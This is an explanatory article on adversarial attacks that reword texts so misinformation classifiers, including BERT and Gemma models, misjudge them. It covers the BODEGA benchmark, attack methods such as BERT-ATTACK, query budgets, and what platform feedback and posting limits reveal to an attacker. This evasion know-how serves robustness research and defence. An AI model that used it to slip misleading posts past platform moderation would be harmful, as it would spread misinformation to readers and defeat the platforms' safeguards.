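# Adversarial rewriting of text to mislead misinformation classifiers under a limited number of queries

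## Misinformation classifiers and the attacks that test them

Platforms that host users' writing, especially social networks, use text classifiers to find unwanted material. A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, here "credible" and "non-credible". The non-credible class covers several kinds of content usually called misinformation, including false claims, propaganda, rumours and heavily slanted news. Some platforms use the classifier only to select posts for human moderators to read, while others act on its results automatically. In either case, an author whose post is rejected can reword it and try again.

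Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, imagine someone who wants to cause panic with the heading "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" If the platform has dealt with similar stories before, its classifier will probably block this one. The person then replaces "approaching" with "coming". The message is the same, so if the new version passes, changing one harmless word was enough to mislead the classifier. Researchers test classifiers by automatically generating many such rewrites and counting how often the decision changes. The results depend a good deal on which texts they attack, what they allow the attacker to know, and how many versions they allow per text.

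### From a text to a decision

A classifier first gives a text a score for how likely it is to be non-credible, then compares that score with a threshold to reach a decision. If f is the classifier, s(x) its score for the text x, and t the threshold (typically 0.5), then f(x) = 1, "non-credible", when s(x) is greater than t, and f(x) = 0, "credible", otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, texts that score 0.51 and 0.99 are both labeled non-credible, while a text that scores 0.49 is labeled credible. An attacker therefore only needs to lower a text's score to t or below, even if it stays far from 0.

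Developers train the classifier on thousands of labeled texts, using a procedure that adjusts its internal numbers until its scores fit the labels. In most of the tasks below, the classifier has no outside source for checking facts, so it can only pick up features of wording that correlate with the labels. It therefore matters what the labels record, which is often something other than truth.

Przybyła and colleagues combined four such tasks from existing datasets into one benchmark, BODEGA. The last column of the table gives the F-score of BERT, a widely used language model that they trained further on each task. The F-score combines the share of flagged texts that were non-credible with the share of non-credible texts that the classifier caught, and a perfect score is 1.

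| Task | Input | What "non-credible" records | Training texts | Non-credible share | BERT's F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | A whole news article | The publisher is known for extreme partisanship | 60,235 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Propaganda | One sentence | Annotators marked a persuasion technique in it | 12,675 | 29% | 0.64 |
| Fact checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | The evidence refutes the claim | 172,763 | 51% | 0.94 |
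| Rumours | A Twitter thread with replies | The thread starts from a rumour | 8,694 | 33% | 0.75 |

**Hyperpartisan news.** For *SemEval-2019 Task 4*, Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues (2019) collected 754,000 articles and labelled each by its publisher, using lists of partisan outlets from BuzzFeed and the website Media Bias/Fact Check. One non-credible example is a piece from the website Crooks and Liars that mocks Fox News for its coverage of a hearing on Obamacare. A credible one is an *Albuquerque Journal* report on a missed deadline for removing Syria's chemical weapons. Nobody judged these articles individually, so a sober article from a partisan outlet carries the wrong label. Kiesel and colleagues suspect that these mislabelled articles are the ones that could have taught a classifier to tell partisan writing from a publisher's house style. They also had a smaller set in which people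 rated each article separately. The team that came first on that set reached 82.2% accuracy there, but only 64.3% on the articles labelled by publisher.

An article written in a hyperpartisan style is not necessarily false. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) analysed 1,627 articles from nine publishers that BuzzFeed journalists had checked claim by claim. Of the 801 articles from hyperpartisan publishers, the journalists rated 458 mostly true. A classifier based on writing style separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with an F-score of 0.78, but its F-score for separating fake from real news was 0.46. A rewrite that gets past a news classifier of this kind has disguised a partisan style, and the original article may well be accurate.

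**Propaganda.** The sentences come from news articles in which professional annotators marked fourteen techniques, such as loaded language, appeals to fear and flag-waving (playing on national feeling). In one example, the writer asks what could justify another American war in a region where earlier ones "have left us bleeding, bankrupt, divided and disillusioned". The annotators marked this as flag-waving, without judging whether it was fair comment. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues built the dataset (*SemEval-2020 Task 11*, 2020) and kept only techniques that a reader can recognise from the text alone. They left out card stacking, for instance, because an annotator would have to compare several sources to spot it. Even so, the annotators' marks agreed only moderately with the final labels, averaging 0.6 on a scale where 1 is full agreement.

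**Fact checking.** The input pairs a one-sentence claim with sentences from Wikipedia to check it against, and the label records whether those sentences support or refute the claim. In one example, the claim is "David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica", and the evidence puts his worldwide record sales at an estimated 140 million. The data come from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), whose annotators wrote 185,445 claims by altering facts from Wikipedia. Their rules tied the label strictly to the evidence. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since she might have both nationalities. That claim belongs in a third class, "not enough information", which BODEGA leaves out.

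**Rumours.** A rumour here is information that spreads without a reliable source, and some rumours turn out to be true. One thread labelled non-credible opens with a post saying that, according to reports, the suspects in the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* are dead. The label would be the same even if the reports were right. Han (2019), in *Neural Language Model Based Training Data Augmentation for Weakly Supervised Early Rumor Detection*, started from hand-labelled threads about six real events and added more automatically by looking for similar texts. Przybyła and colleagues kept the *Charlie Hebdo* threads for testing and trained on the other five events, so the classifier is tested on an event it wasn't trained on.

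### What counts as an adversarial example

The classifier under test is the victim classifier, f. Take a text x with the correct label y, and let an attack method turn it into a rewrite x*. The rewrite is an adversarial example if it meets two conditions:

1. f(x*) ≠ f(x), so the victim classifier has changed its decision.
2. x* means the same as x, so y is still the correct label.

A computer can check the first condition instantly, but the second requires judgement. Since nobody can read every rewrite in a large experiment, researchers mostly use automatic measures of similarity instead. Without the second condition the task would be trivial, because an attacker could get a propaganda sentence past a filter by replacing it with unrelated text, such as a weather report.

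Przybyła and colleagues give an example from the propaganda task. The sentence begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and says that the Trump administration can only be seen as firm with Russia. The classifier, a BiLSTM, is a small neural network trained only on the task's texts. It correctly labelled the sentence as propaganda, with 94.76% certainty. The attack method, BERT-ATTACK, looks for words the classifier is sensitive to and uses BERT to propose replacements that fit the context. It submitted reworded versions one at a time, each counting as a query. The 26th replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the classifier changed its decision to "no propaganda", with 54.65% certainty.

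The classifier ended up close to undecided, but the attacker only needs the score to cross the threshold. "Despite" and "Given" are not synonyms, since the first concedes a point and the second offers it as a reason. The example still works because the correct label stays the same. The loaded word "Hysteria" is still there, and a reader who found the first sentence manipulative would find the second manipulative too. In a fact-checking claim, a swap of this size could easily turn a true statement into a false one, so how much a text can be reworded without changing its correct label depends on the task.

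The idea of adversarial examples comes from image recognition. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make a neural network misjudge a picture by adding specially computed noise that people can barely see. Changes to text are harder to hide, because a word can't be altered very slightly the way a pixel can, and readers can notice even a single-character edit. They are also harder to compute. An attacker can calculate in which direction to change an image's pixels and then change them slightly, but the same calculation on a text tends to lead to a point between words that doesn't correspond to any actual text.

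Attack methods get around this by working with edits that a reader will either miss or not mind. Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, sort the methods by the size of the unit that they change:

- Character-level methods insert, delete, swap or replace letters, and count on the reader to see a typing error or nothing at all.
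- Word-level methods put in synonyms or other words that suit the context.
- Sentence-level methods add, remove or paraphrase whole sentences.

Przybyła and Saggion (2023), in *ERINIA*, put the number of possible edits at (V × N)^k for k word replacements in a text of N words, with a dictionary of V words. The "Despite" sentence has 23 words, so a dictionary of 10,000 gives 230,000 ways to replace one word and about 53 billion ways to make two replacements in a row. Nearly all of these would wreck the sentence. An attacker can't try them blindly, so an attack's success depends on how well it chooses the next version to submit, and that choice depends on what the attacker knows.

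### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the victim classifier, including its parameters, and can compute which parts of the text most affect its decision. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Przybyła and colleagues find neither assumption realistic for a platform's filter. Platforms do not usually publish their classifiers, and probably update them often, but an outsider can still guess something about their design because developers tend to build on the same few language models. BODEGA therefore uses a grey-box setting, in which the attacker knows the classifier's general design and has its training data, but not its parameters. This still gives the attacker considerable help, because someone with the training data can build an approximate private copy of the classifier and practise on it.

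Attack settings also differ in what each query returns. With score access, the attacker sees the classifier's numerical confidence, while label-only access shows just the decision. Suppose an early rewrite of the "Despite" sentence had lowered the confidence from 95% to 70%. An attacker with score access would keep that change and build on it. An attacker with label-only access would still have seen "propaganda" and would not have known that the change had helped. BODEGA gives attackers score access and counts their queries but does not limit them. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that real platforms reveal far less.

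Attacks also differ in their aim. Alsmadi and colleagues explain that, in the wider literature, a targeted attack pushes the classifier towards one particular wrong answer. Misinformation research uses the term more narrowly, for an attack that starts only from non-credible texts the victim classifier has correctly flagged and succeeds when one of them passes as credible. An author whose post has been blocked by a filter is in this situation. An untargeted attack starts from any text and counts any changed decision. It may cause a harmless article to be flagged, or a propaganda sentence that the classifier had missed to be caught. Both changes show that the classifier is brittle, but a propagandist would gain nothing from having propaganda caught. Success rates for targeted and untargeted attacks are therefore not interchangeable.

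BODEGA also assumes that the attacker can change any part of the input. This is natural for news and propaganda, where the author wrote the whole text. In the rumour task, however, the input includes other users' replies, and in fact checking it includes the evidence. Przybyła and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that anonymous accounts can post replies and that people do tamper with Wikipedia. An attacker who could change only the claim would have a harder job.

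### Why accuracy is not robustness

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a fixed collection of labelled texts held back from training. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well the classifier will withstand an attacker, who writes texts in response to it and needs to find only one mistake. As a rough illustration, suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time and each rewrite of a text has an independent 5% chance of fooling it. The chance that at least one of 26 rewrites succeeds would then be 74%. Rewrites of the same sentence are not independent, so the real figure could be much lower, or higher if the attacker uses the classifier's scores to guide the search.

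A test set can also share the quirks of the training data. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims in the FEVER data without any evidence. It still scored 61.7% on three classes, where guessing gives 33.3%. The annotators had often made false claims by negating true ones, so claims containing "did not" were labelled "refuted" 83% of the time in the training data. The test claims had the same pattern. According to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a similar model scored 79.09% from the claim alone and 92.24% with the evidence on just the two classes that BODEGA keeps. Much of a model's apparent skill at checking facts could therefore come from the phrasing of the claim, which the claim's author controls.

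Schuster and colleagues then wrote new pairs of claim and evidence in which such phrases did not help predict the label. BERT's accuracy with access to the evidence fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. These pairs are not adversarial examples in the sense defined above, because they state different facts from the originals. But they show that a classifier can score well on a standard test without reliably checking claims against evidence.

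The problem extends beyond fact checking. Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 248 papers on misinformation detection. Of those that reported performance, about 70% claimed accuracy above 80% on at least one task. Xiao and Mayer found that the methods often relied on easily evaded stand-ins for misleading content, and that they did poorly on topics outside their training data.

### Early work

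Concern about opponents who adapt to text filters is older than the neural networks now in use. Przybyła and colleagues trace it to work on spam by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004. The first tests on misinformation were largely manual. In the FEVER 2.0 contest of 2019, participants tried to break fact-checking systems by writing new claims that required, for example, arithmetic or reasoning about dates. Only three teams submitted valid entries. The same year, Zhou and colleagues tested fake-news detectors with simple changes made by hand. Automatic methods followed. In 2020, Le and colleagues showed that an attacker could sway a classifier by adding a comment below an article, without changing the article itself. Also in 2020, Jin and colleagues tested their word-replacement method, TextFooler, and found a fake-news classifier considerably harder to fool than classifiers for topic or sentiment.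 It is hard to tell how widely that finding applies, because almost every study used its own dataset, victim classifier and attack. BODEGA was built to give such studies a common basis for comparison.

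## What platforms let an attacker try and see

The attacker in BODEGA sees the classifier's scores and can make unlimited queries. An author on a real platform can try far fewer versions of a post, because of posting limits and suspensions, and learns much less from each one, because of delays and hidden penalties. The outcome also depends heavily on whether a classifier makes the decision.

### Where classifiers decide and where people do

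Xiao and Mayer describe moderation as heavily manual, with users reporting posts and human moderators dealing with them. They cite Twitter's former head of trust and safety, who wrote in October 2023 that detecting misinformation automatically on a large scale was still a hard problem with no general solution.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has since moved further towards human judgement. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, which relied on outside organisations, and introduce Community Notes. Users write these notes, and a note appears on a post once contributors who typically disagree with each other rate it helpful. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, last updated in June 2026, the company still removes misinformation, but only if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political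 processes. The false heading about radioactive dust could qualify for removal because of the risk of physical harm. A hyperpartisan article or a sentence of flag-waving usually would not qualify, so its author may have no filter to get past.

Meta also described changes to its automated systems in its January 2025 announcement, *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*. It would wait for a user's report before acting on less serious violations, and it had started using large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, as a second check on some posts before taking action. An attacker whose post received this check would have to get a rewrite past two quite different systems.

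Meta's fact-checking was still in place outside the United States in March 2026 (Tech Policy Press, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*). In September Meta began testing Community Notes in sixteen Latin American countries, and Bell (2026, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*) reported that the company was suggesting its work with fact-checkers could end. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation, asked it to keep both fact-checking and the notes (The Straits Times, 2026, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*).

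Rewording that might fool a classifier, such as replacing "approaching" with "coming", makes no difference to a Community Notes contributor who reads the post and knows that it is false. But notes are rare. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) calculated from Meta's figures that 1.4 million contributors had produced about 0.036 published notes each. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. If that is at all typical, most people who post falsehoods there have little reason to reword them to avoid a note.

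Classifiers still make many decisions about other content. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, requires platforms to send a record of each decision to restrict content to a public database. In August 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.7 billion records from the previous 180 days, submitted by 365 platforms, and 42% of the decisions were fully automated. These records cover all kinds of restrictions, including the removal of unsafe products from online marketplaces, so the 42% figure is weak evidence of how often decisions about misinformation are automated.

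The share also depends on how each platform fills in the form. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the database with the reports that eight large social media platforms published for the second half of 2025. TikTok recorded 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram recorded none, although their own reports described extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual and dated them to the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

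The platforms also had to report how well their automated systems perform, including their precision (the share of flagged items that broke the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the systems caught).

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| X | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
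| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 |

Taken at face value, YouTube's figures mean its system was right 99% of the time but missed nearly everything it was meant to catch. Both can be true if rule-breaking items are rare, because a system that leaves harmless posts alone is then usually right. The platforms calculated these figures themselves, for all kinds of prohibited content together. The figures do not measure how well the systems handle rewritten versions of blocked posts.

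### How many versions an author can post

Researchers who limit the number of queries need a realistic figure. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, write that social media platforms do not disclose how many posts a user may submit, but that estimates range from 10 to 100 a day. As example sources, they cite help pages from Simplified and Buffer, tools that companies use to schedule posts on several networks at once. For most of their experiments, they settled on a limit of 50 attempts per text.

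Buffer's *Daily posting limits* now lists 10 posts a day for unverified YouTube users, 25 for TikTok, 35 for Facebook, 50 for Instagram and LinkedIn, and 100 for Mastodon and Bluesky. The Threads limit of 250 is outside the estimated range. Buffer set these limits itself, with the networks' guidelines in mind, and they count only posts sent through Buffer. A customer who reaches a limit can keep posting in the network's own app.

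Other scheduling tools set quite different limits. According to Orias's *What are the daily posting limits for?*, Postcron allows 144 posts a day on a Facebook page, about four times Buffer's figure, but only 30 on Twitter. Publer's *What are the daily post limits?* explains that networks other than Twitter have no explicit daily limit, and that Publer chose its own to prevent abuse and share out its resources. The estimate of 10 to 100 therefore reflects the caution of scheduling companies more than any rule a platform enforces.

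X publishes its limits on a help page, and Bluesky publishes its limits for developers in *Rate Limits*. Meta publishes limits for posts made through its API, the interface that lets other software post on a user's behalf. The limits for Instagram are in Meta's *Instagram Platform*, and those for Threads are in its *Overview* and *Retrieve and Manage Replies*.

| Platform | Published limit per account | What counts towards it |
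|---|---|---|
| X, unverified accounts | 50 original posts and 200 replies a day | Posts from any device or app |
| Bluesky | 1,666 records an hour, 11,666 a day | Everything the account creates, including likes |
| Instagram | 100 posts in 24 hours | Only posts sent through the API |
| Threads | 250 posts and 1,000 replies in 24 hours | Only posts and replies sent through the API |

The Instagram limit does not restrict someone typing on a phone. Meta introduced it at 25 posts a day, and *Introducing Instagram Content Publishing API* (2021) explained that a business that reached the limit could keep posting in the Instagram app.

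X's daily limit for unverified accounts happens to match the 50 attempts in the experiments, but it is recent. heise online's *X* found an archived copy of the help page from 5 May 2026 that listed a limit of 2,400 posts a day for every account. The current page still includes the old figure further down. X also divides the daily limit into smaller half-hourly limits, which slows down anyone trying many versions quickly.

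A posting limit also differs from a query budget, because it caps an account's posts per day, while a query budget caps the queries an attacker may make for one text. Someone who used an unverified X account for a single text could post 350 versions in a week, or 700 with two accounts. Someone with ten texts and one account would have five attempts a day for each. The budget of 50 is better understood as a reasonable guess about a fairly patient attacker than as a measurement of any platform.

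Sanctions could end the attempts much sooner. YouTube, for example, has long closed channels that receive three strikes within 90 days. An attacker who gets a strike for each rejected version would have three attempts, but a filter that blocks posts before publication might let them try again without penalty. Repeatedly submitting nearly the same text can also reveal an attacker.

The DSA's own suspension rule rarely applies to misinformation, much of which is legal. Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable time. The platform must consider the number of such items, their share of the user's posts, their seriousness and, where possible, the user's intent. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions enforced their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital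 Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms therefore mostly decide for themselves how many attempts an author gets before a suspension.

### What an author learns from each attempt

An attacker whose post disappears has something close to label-only access. A post that stays up is harder to interpret. The classifier may have passed it, nobody may have reviewed it yet, or the platform may be showing it to fewer people, a practice often called shadow banning. An attacker who mistakes shadow banning for success will stop too early or base the next rewrite on a version that failed. Low view counts might suggest shadow banning, but many ordinary posts also have few readers.

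In the European Union, platforms are not supposed to hide such penalties. The final text of the DSA, from the Council of the European Union, requires them to send the author a "statement of reasons" for any restriction they impose because a post is illegal or breaks their terms. This includes demotion, meaning reduced visibility, as well as removal and suspension of the account. The statement must arrive no later than the date the restriction begins. It has to include:

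- what the platform did, and for how long
- the facts behind the decision
- whether automated means detected the post or helped to decide the case
- which law or which of the platform's terms the post broke, and why
- how the author can challenge the decision.

Platforms do not have to notify the author if they have no contact details for them, or if the post is deceptive bulk commercial content.

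The item on automation may be the most useful part of an Article 17 statement to an attacker. Without it, an author whose post is removed cannot tell whether the decision came from a classifier or from a moderator acting on a user's complaint, and a rewrite that fools the classifier might not satisfy the moderator. But Article 17 does not require platforms to give a numerical score, so even a complete statement does not provide score access.

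It is harder to decide how much the platform should explain. The law requires reasons "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", because an author who has been treated unfairly needs to know what to contest. But the same detail helps an attacker. Many simulated attacks begin by removing each word in turn to find the ones that matter most. This takes one query per word, or 23 for the "Despite" sentence from the propaganda task. A statement that pointed to the offending words would give the attacker much of this information without those queries.

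In practice, the reasons platforms give for their decisions are often vague. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that platforms frequently use generic categories and refer to their terms of service without naming the provision. The most common entry in the Commission's database is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Such vague reasons give attackers little useful information, but they also leave wrongly blocked users unsure why they were blocked. The database contains details of each decision but no direct link to the post, so an attacker could not use it alone to train a copy of a platform's classifier.

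Delay reduces the number of attempts an attacker can make and the usefulness of each answer. If each decision took a day, the 26 queries used on the "Despite" sentence would take almost four weeks, by which time a false report about a fire would probably be old news. The attacker could post many versions at once, but would then have to choose them all without seeing any results. Delays can be much longer than a day. On Pinterest, where most of the content is visual, Trujillo and colleagues found a median of 372 days between when an item was created and when the platform made a decision about it.

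An author in the European Union can also appeal instead of rewriting. Platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they may not resolve them by automated means alone. An appeal puts the same text before qualified staff, so it does not use up a query and reveals little about the classifier. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed under the DSA, so many authors of blocked posts could get them restored without rewriting them. The 30% is not the error rate of the platforms' classifiers, since users choose which decisions to appeal and people made some of those decisions.

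Authors who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). These bodies normally have up to 90 days to decide, and their decisions do not bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. This process is too slow to be much use to someone spreading a false story while it is topical. An attacker cannot flood the system with complaints either, because platforms must stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

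### How people reword posts in practice

People reword posts to get past moderation often enough that the practice has a name, "algospeak". Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators about it for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023). The creators changed or invented words, such as "le$bean" for "lesbian", hoping that their audience would recognise them but the platform's software would not. They mostly relied on their own ideas of how the software worked, whereas a simulated attacker gets an answer to every query. Many of them thought the moderation they were avoiding was unjustified, and a word like "lesbian" has nothing to do with misinformation.

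In *Folk Theories of Avoiding Content Moderation* (2022), Moran, Grasso and Koltai analysed the themes of Instagram posts and short-lived "stories" from a sample of users opposed to vaccines. These users varied the spelling of vaccine-related words to disguise them, and used Instagram's own features to keep their material in circulation.

Both studies show that users adapt their wording to what they believe about moderation. Neither can give a success rate, because researchers who collect posts from a platform see only the ones that survived and can't count the versions that the platform blocked or the user gave up on. Motives are also hard to infer from the posts alone, because a coded spelling can become a habit or a sign of belonging to a group. A disguised word in a post that is still online may have evaded a classifier, or there may have been no classifier checking for that word.

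## Simulated attacks without a query limit

In a simulation, researchers can record every version of a text that an attacker submits, including the rejected ones that never appear on a platform. BODEGA sets no limit on the number of queries, so its results show how often an attacker succeeds when free to keep searching, and how many queries the search takes.

### The benchmark

Przybyła and colleagues set aside about 400 texts from each of BODEGA's four tasks for the attacks. They kept the number small because some attack methods need a great deal of computing. They trained four victim classifiers for each task:

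- BiLSTM, the small network from the "Despite" example, with about 1 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts)
- BERT, with about 110 million parameters, which has already learned from a large body of general text
- Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, two of Google's generative language models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

They then ran eight attack methods against each of the four classifiers on each of the four tasks, once untargeted and once targeted, for a total of 256 experiments.

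### How the BODEGA score works

The BODEGA score combines the two conditions for an adversarial example, a changed decision and an unchanged meaning, in one number. For an original text x and a rewrite x*, it is a product of three parts:

BODEGA(x, x*) = Con(x, x*) × Sem(x, x*) × Char(x, x*)

- Con, the confusion score, is 1 if f(x*) ≠ f(x) and 0 otherwise.
- Sem, the semantic similarity, comes from BLEURT, a language model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 1. For longer texts, BODEGA pairs each sentence with its nearest counterpart in the rewrite and averages the ratings.
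- Char, the character similarity, is 1 − L/M. L is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. M is the length of the longer text.

BODEGA multiplies the parts of its score, so a rewrite that fails badly on one part gets a low score even if it does well on the others. If BODEGA averaged the parts instead, a method that returned every text unchanged would score 0.67 despite never fooling the classifier.

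In the sentence where BERT-ATTACK replaced "Despite" with "Given", the decision changed, so Con is 1. The replacement takes six edits and the sentence has 131 characters, so Char is 1 − 6/131 = 0.95. If Sem is 0.72, the average for BERT-ATTACK's successful propaganda rewrites against the same classifier, the score is 1 × 0.72 × 0.95, or about 0.69.

The score for a set of texts is the average over all of them, with failed attacks counted as 0. If S of N attacks succeed, this average equals S/N times the mean of Sem × Char among the successes. BERT-ATTACK fooled the BiLSTM on 80% of the propaganda texts, with an average semantic similarity of 0.72 and character similarity of 0.91. Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.52 rather than the reported 0.53, because the product of rounded averages differs slightly from the average of the products.

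Many other studies fix a threshold for similarity. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, accept a rewrite only if its similarity to the original is at least ε, and then report how far the classifier's accuracy falls. Choosing ε is difficult. In one fact-checking example, BERT-ATTACK changed the year given for the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* from 1986 to 1987. Changing one character in about 260 would satisfy almost any threshold, but it made the claim false. In a news article, however, an attacker could replace several words without changing the message. Przybyła and colleagues saw no easy way to find a threshold that guarantees an unchanged label, so they count only the rewrites that changed the classifier's decision and grade them by similarity.

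This removes an arbitrary cut-off, but the *Hannah and Her Sisters* rewrite still scores highly, and was among the 20 best-scoring rewrites that Przybyła and colleagues picked out for that task. Different attacks can also get similar scores. On news, BAE scored 0.36 and TextFooler 0.34. BAE fooled the classifiers on 60% of the articles and TextFooler on 77%, but BAE's successful rewrites stayed closer to the originals, with a semantic similarity of 0.61 against 0.46.

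### How the attacks search

Five of the eight methods change a text step by step, always making the change that helps most at that moment. Computer scientists call this a greedy search. The most successful of them is BERT-ATTACK, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, built to turn BERT against classifiers based on BERT. It works in three stages:

1. **Ranking the words.** The method hides each word in turn and submits the result. If o(S) is the classifier's score for the correct label on the full text S, and o(S∖w) is its score with the word w hidden, the importance of w is I(w) = o(S) − o(S∖w). A large drop means the classifier relied heavily on that word.
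2. **Finding replacements.** BERT reads the original text and lists likely words for every position. This happens on the attacker's own computer and uses no queries. Li and colleagues leave the original word visible at this stage, because with "cat" hidden in "I like the cat", BERT would find "dog" just as suitable.
3. **Trying them.** Starting with the most important word, the method submits the text with each candidate in place. If the decision changes, it stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowered the score most and goes on to the next word.

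If the ranking took one query for each of the 23 words in the "Despite" sentence, only three of the attack's 26 queries were left for trying replacements. On an easy text, an attack can use most of its queries to find out where to edit.

A word's opposite often fits the context as well as a synonym does. Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove opposites when they attacked classifiers of positive and negative reviews, where such a swap would obviously reverse the true label. They did not describe this filter for their other tasks.

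In one test, BERT-ATTACK cut a fake-news classifier's accuracy from 97.8% to 15.5% on articles averaging 885 words. It changed 1.1% of the words, or about ten per article, and needed 1,558 queries on average.

TextFooler, Jin and colleagues' method, also starts by ranking words, but does so by deleting each word instead of hiding it. It takes replacements from a list of near-synonyms, keeps those that are the same part of speech as the original word, and discards any that take the text below the similarity threshold. When several candidates for a word would change the classifier's decision, it picks the one that keeps the text closest to the original. On the same fake-news articles, it reduced accuracy to 19.3%, changed 11.7% of the words and used 4,403 queries. The stricter choice of synonyms did not reduce the number of words changed, because more replacements are needed when each has less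 effect on the classifier.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word meanings. The software library TextAttack also implements it as a greedy search. PWWS ranks a word highly if the classifier depends on it and one of its synonyms shifts the classifier's score, so it has to test synonyms throughout the text before making its first change. This helps explain why it used about 2,000 queries per news article against all four victim classifiers, regardless of how easy each was to fool.

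BAE resembles BERT-ATTACK but can also insert new words. It did much worse on every task, and Przybyła and colleagues attribute such gaps to small implementation details.

DeepWordBug is also greedy, but it works at the character level, misspelling an important word so that the classifier no longer recognises it.

Two methods, Genetic and SememePSO, search with a population of rewrites. Genetic keeps many partly reworded versions of a text, selects the most promising, and combines and rewords them again. SememePSO does something similar with a technique modelled on the movement of swarms. Both can find combinations of changes that a greedy search would miss, but they test many versions that don't lead to a successful rewrite.

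SCPN paraphrases whole sentences. Its developers trained it on English sentences paired with versions that had been translated into Czech and back. It produces about a dozen paraphrases and submits them to the victim. It is the only one of the eight attacks that does not use the victim's scores to guide its search.

### Results by task

The table gives each method's BODEGA score in untargeted attacks, with the mean number of queries per text in brackets. Both are averaged over the four victims.

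| Method | News | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.56 (910) | 0.46 (76) | 0.57 (153) | 0.25 (860) |
| Genetic | 0.38 (1,741) | 0.49 (887) | 0.52 (846) | 0.24 (2,605) |
| PWWS | 0.37 (2,052) | 0.46 (132) | 0.48 (226) | 0.21 (1,107) |
| TextFooler | 0.34 (793) | 0.41 (62) | 0.46 (110) | 0.18 (654) |
| SememePSO | 0.19 (309) | 0.41 (100) | 0.44 (145) | 0.12 (330) |
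| BAE | 0.36 (589) | 0.14 (33) | 0.35 (79) | 0.10 (311) |
| DeepWordBug | 0.25 (391) | 0.20 (27) | 0.26 (54) | 0.13 (236) |
| SCPN | 0.00 (12) | 0.11 (12) | 0.07 (12) | 0.01 (11) |

BERT-ATTACK has the best score on three tasks. Genetic scores slightly higher on propaganda but uses almost twelve times as many queries. SCPN changed the decision on 82% of the news articles but scored zero on that task because the character similarity was 0.02, which means almost nothing of the original was left.

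DeepWordBug's rewrites were the closest to their originals on every task. On news, their semantic similarity was 0.78 and their character similarity rounded to 1. But the method fooled the classifiers on only a third of the news articles. A typing error often isn't enough to change the decision, so the attacker has to replace the word.

Text length accounts for much of the difference in the number of queries. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) gives average lengths of 22 words for the propaganda texts, 47 for fact checking, 146 for rumours and 314 for news. BERT-ATTACK therefore used about three queries per word on propaganda, fact checking and news, and about six on rumours, where it failed more often and so tried more candidates. Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern for TextFooler against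 BERT, which took 166 queries for film reviews averaging 20 words and 4,403 for the articles averaging 885.

Attacking a longer text takes more queries, but the attacker has more places to make a change, and each change alters a smaller share of the text. BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 90% of the news articles and 72% of the propaganda sentences. In one article on the Syrian war, it changed "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo" in a passage followed by several hundred more words. The classifier changed its decision, but the article's message stayed much the same.

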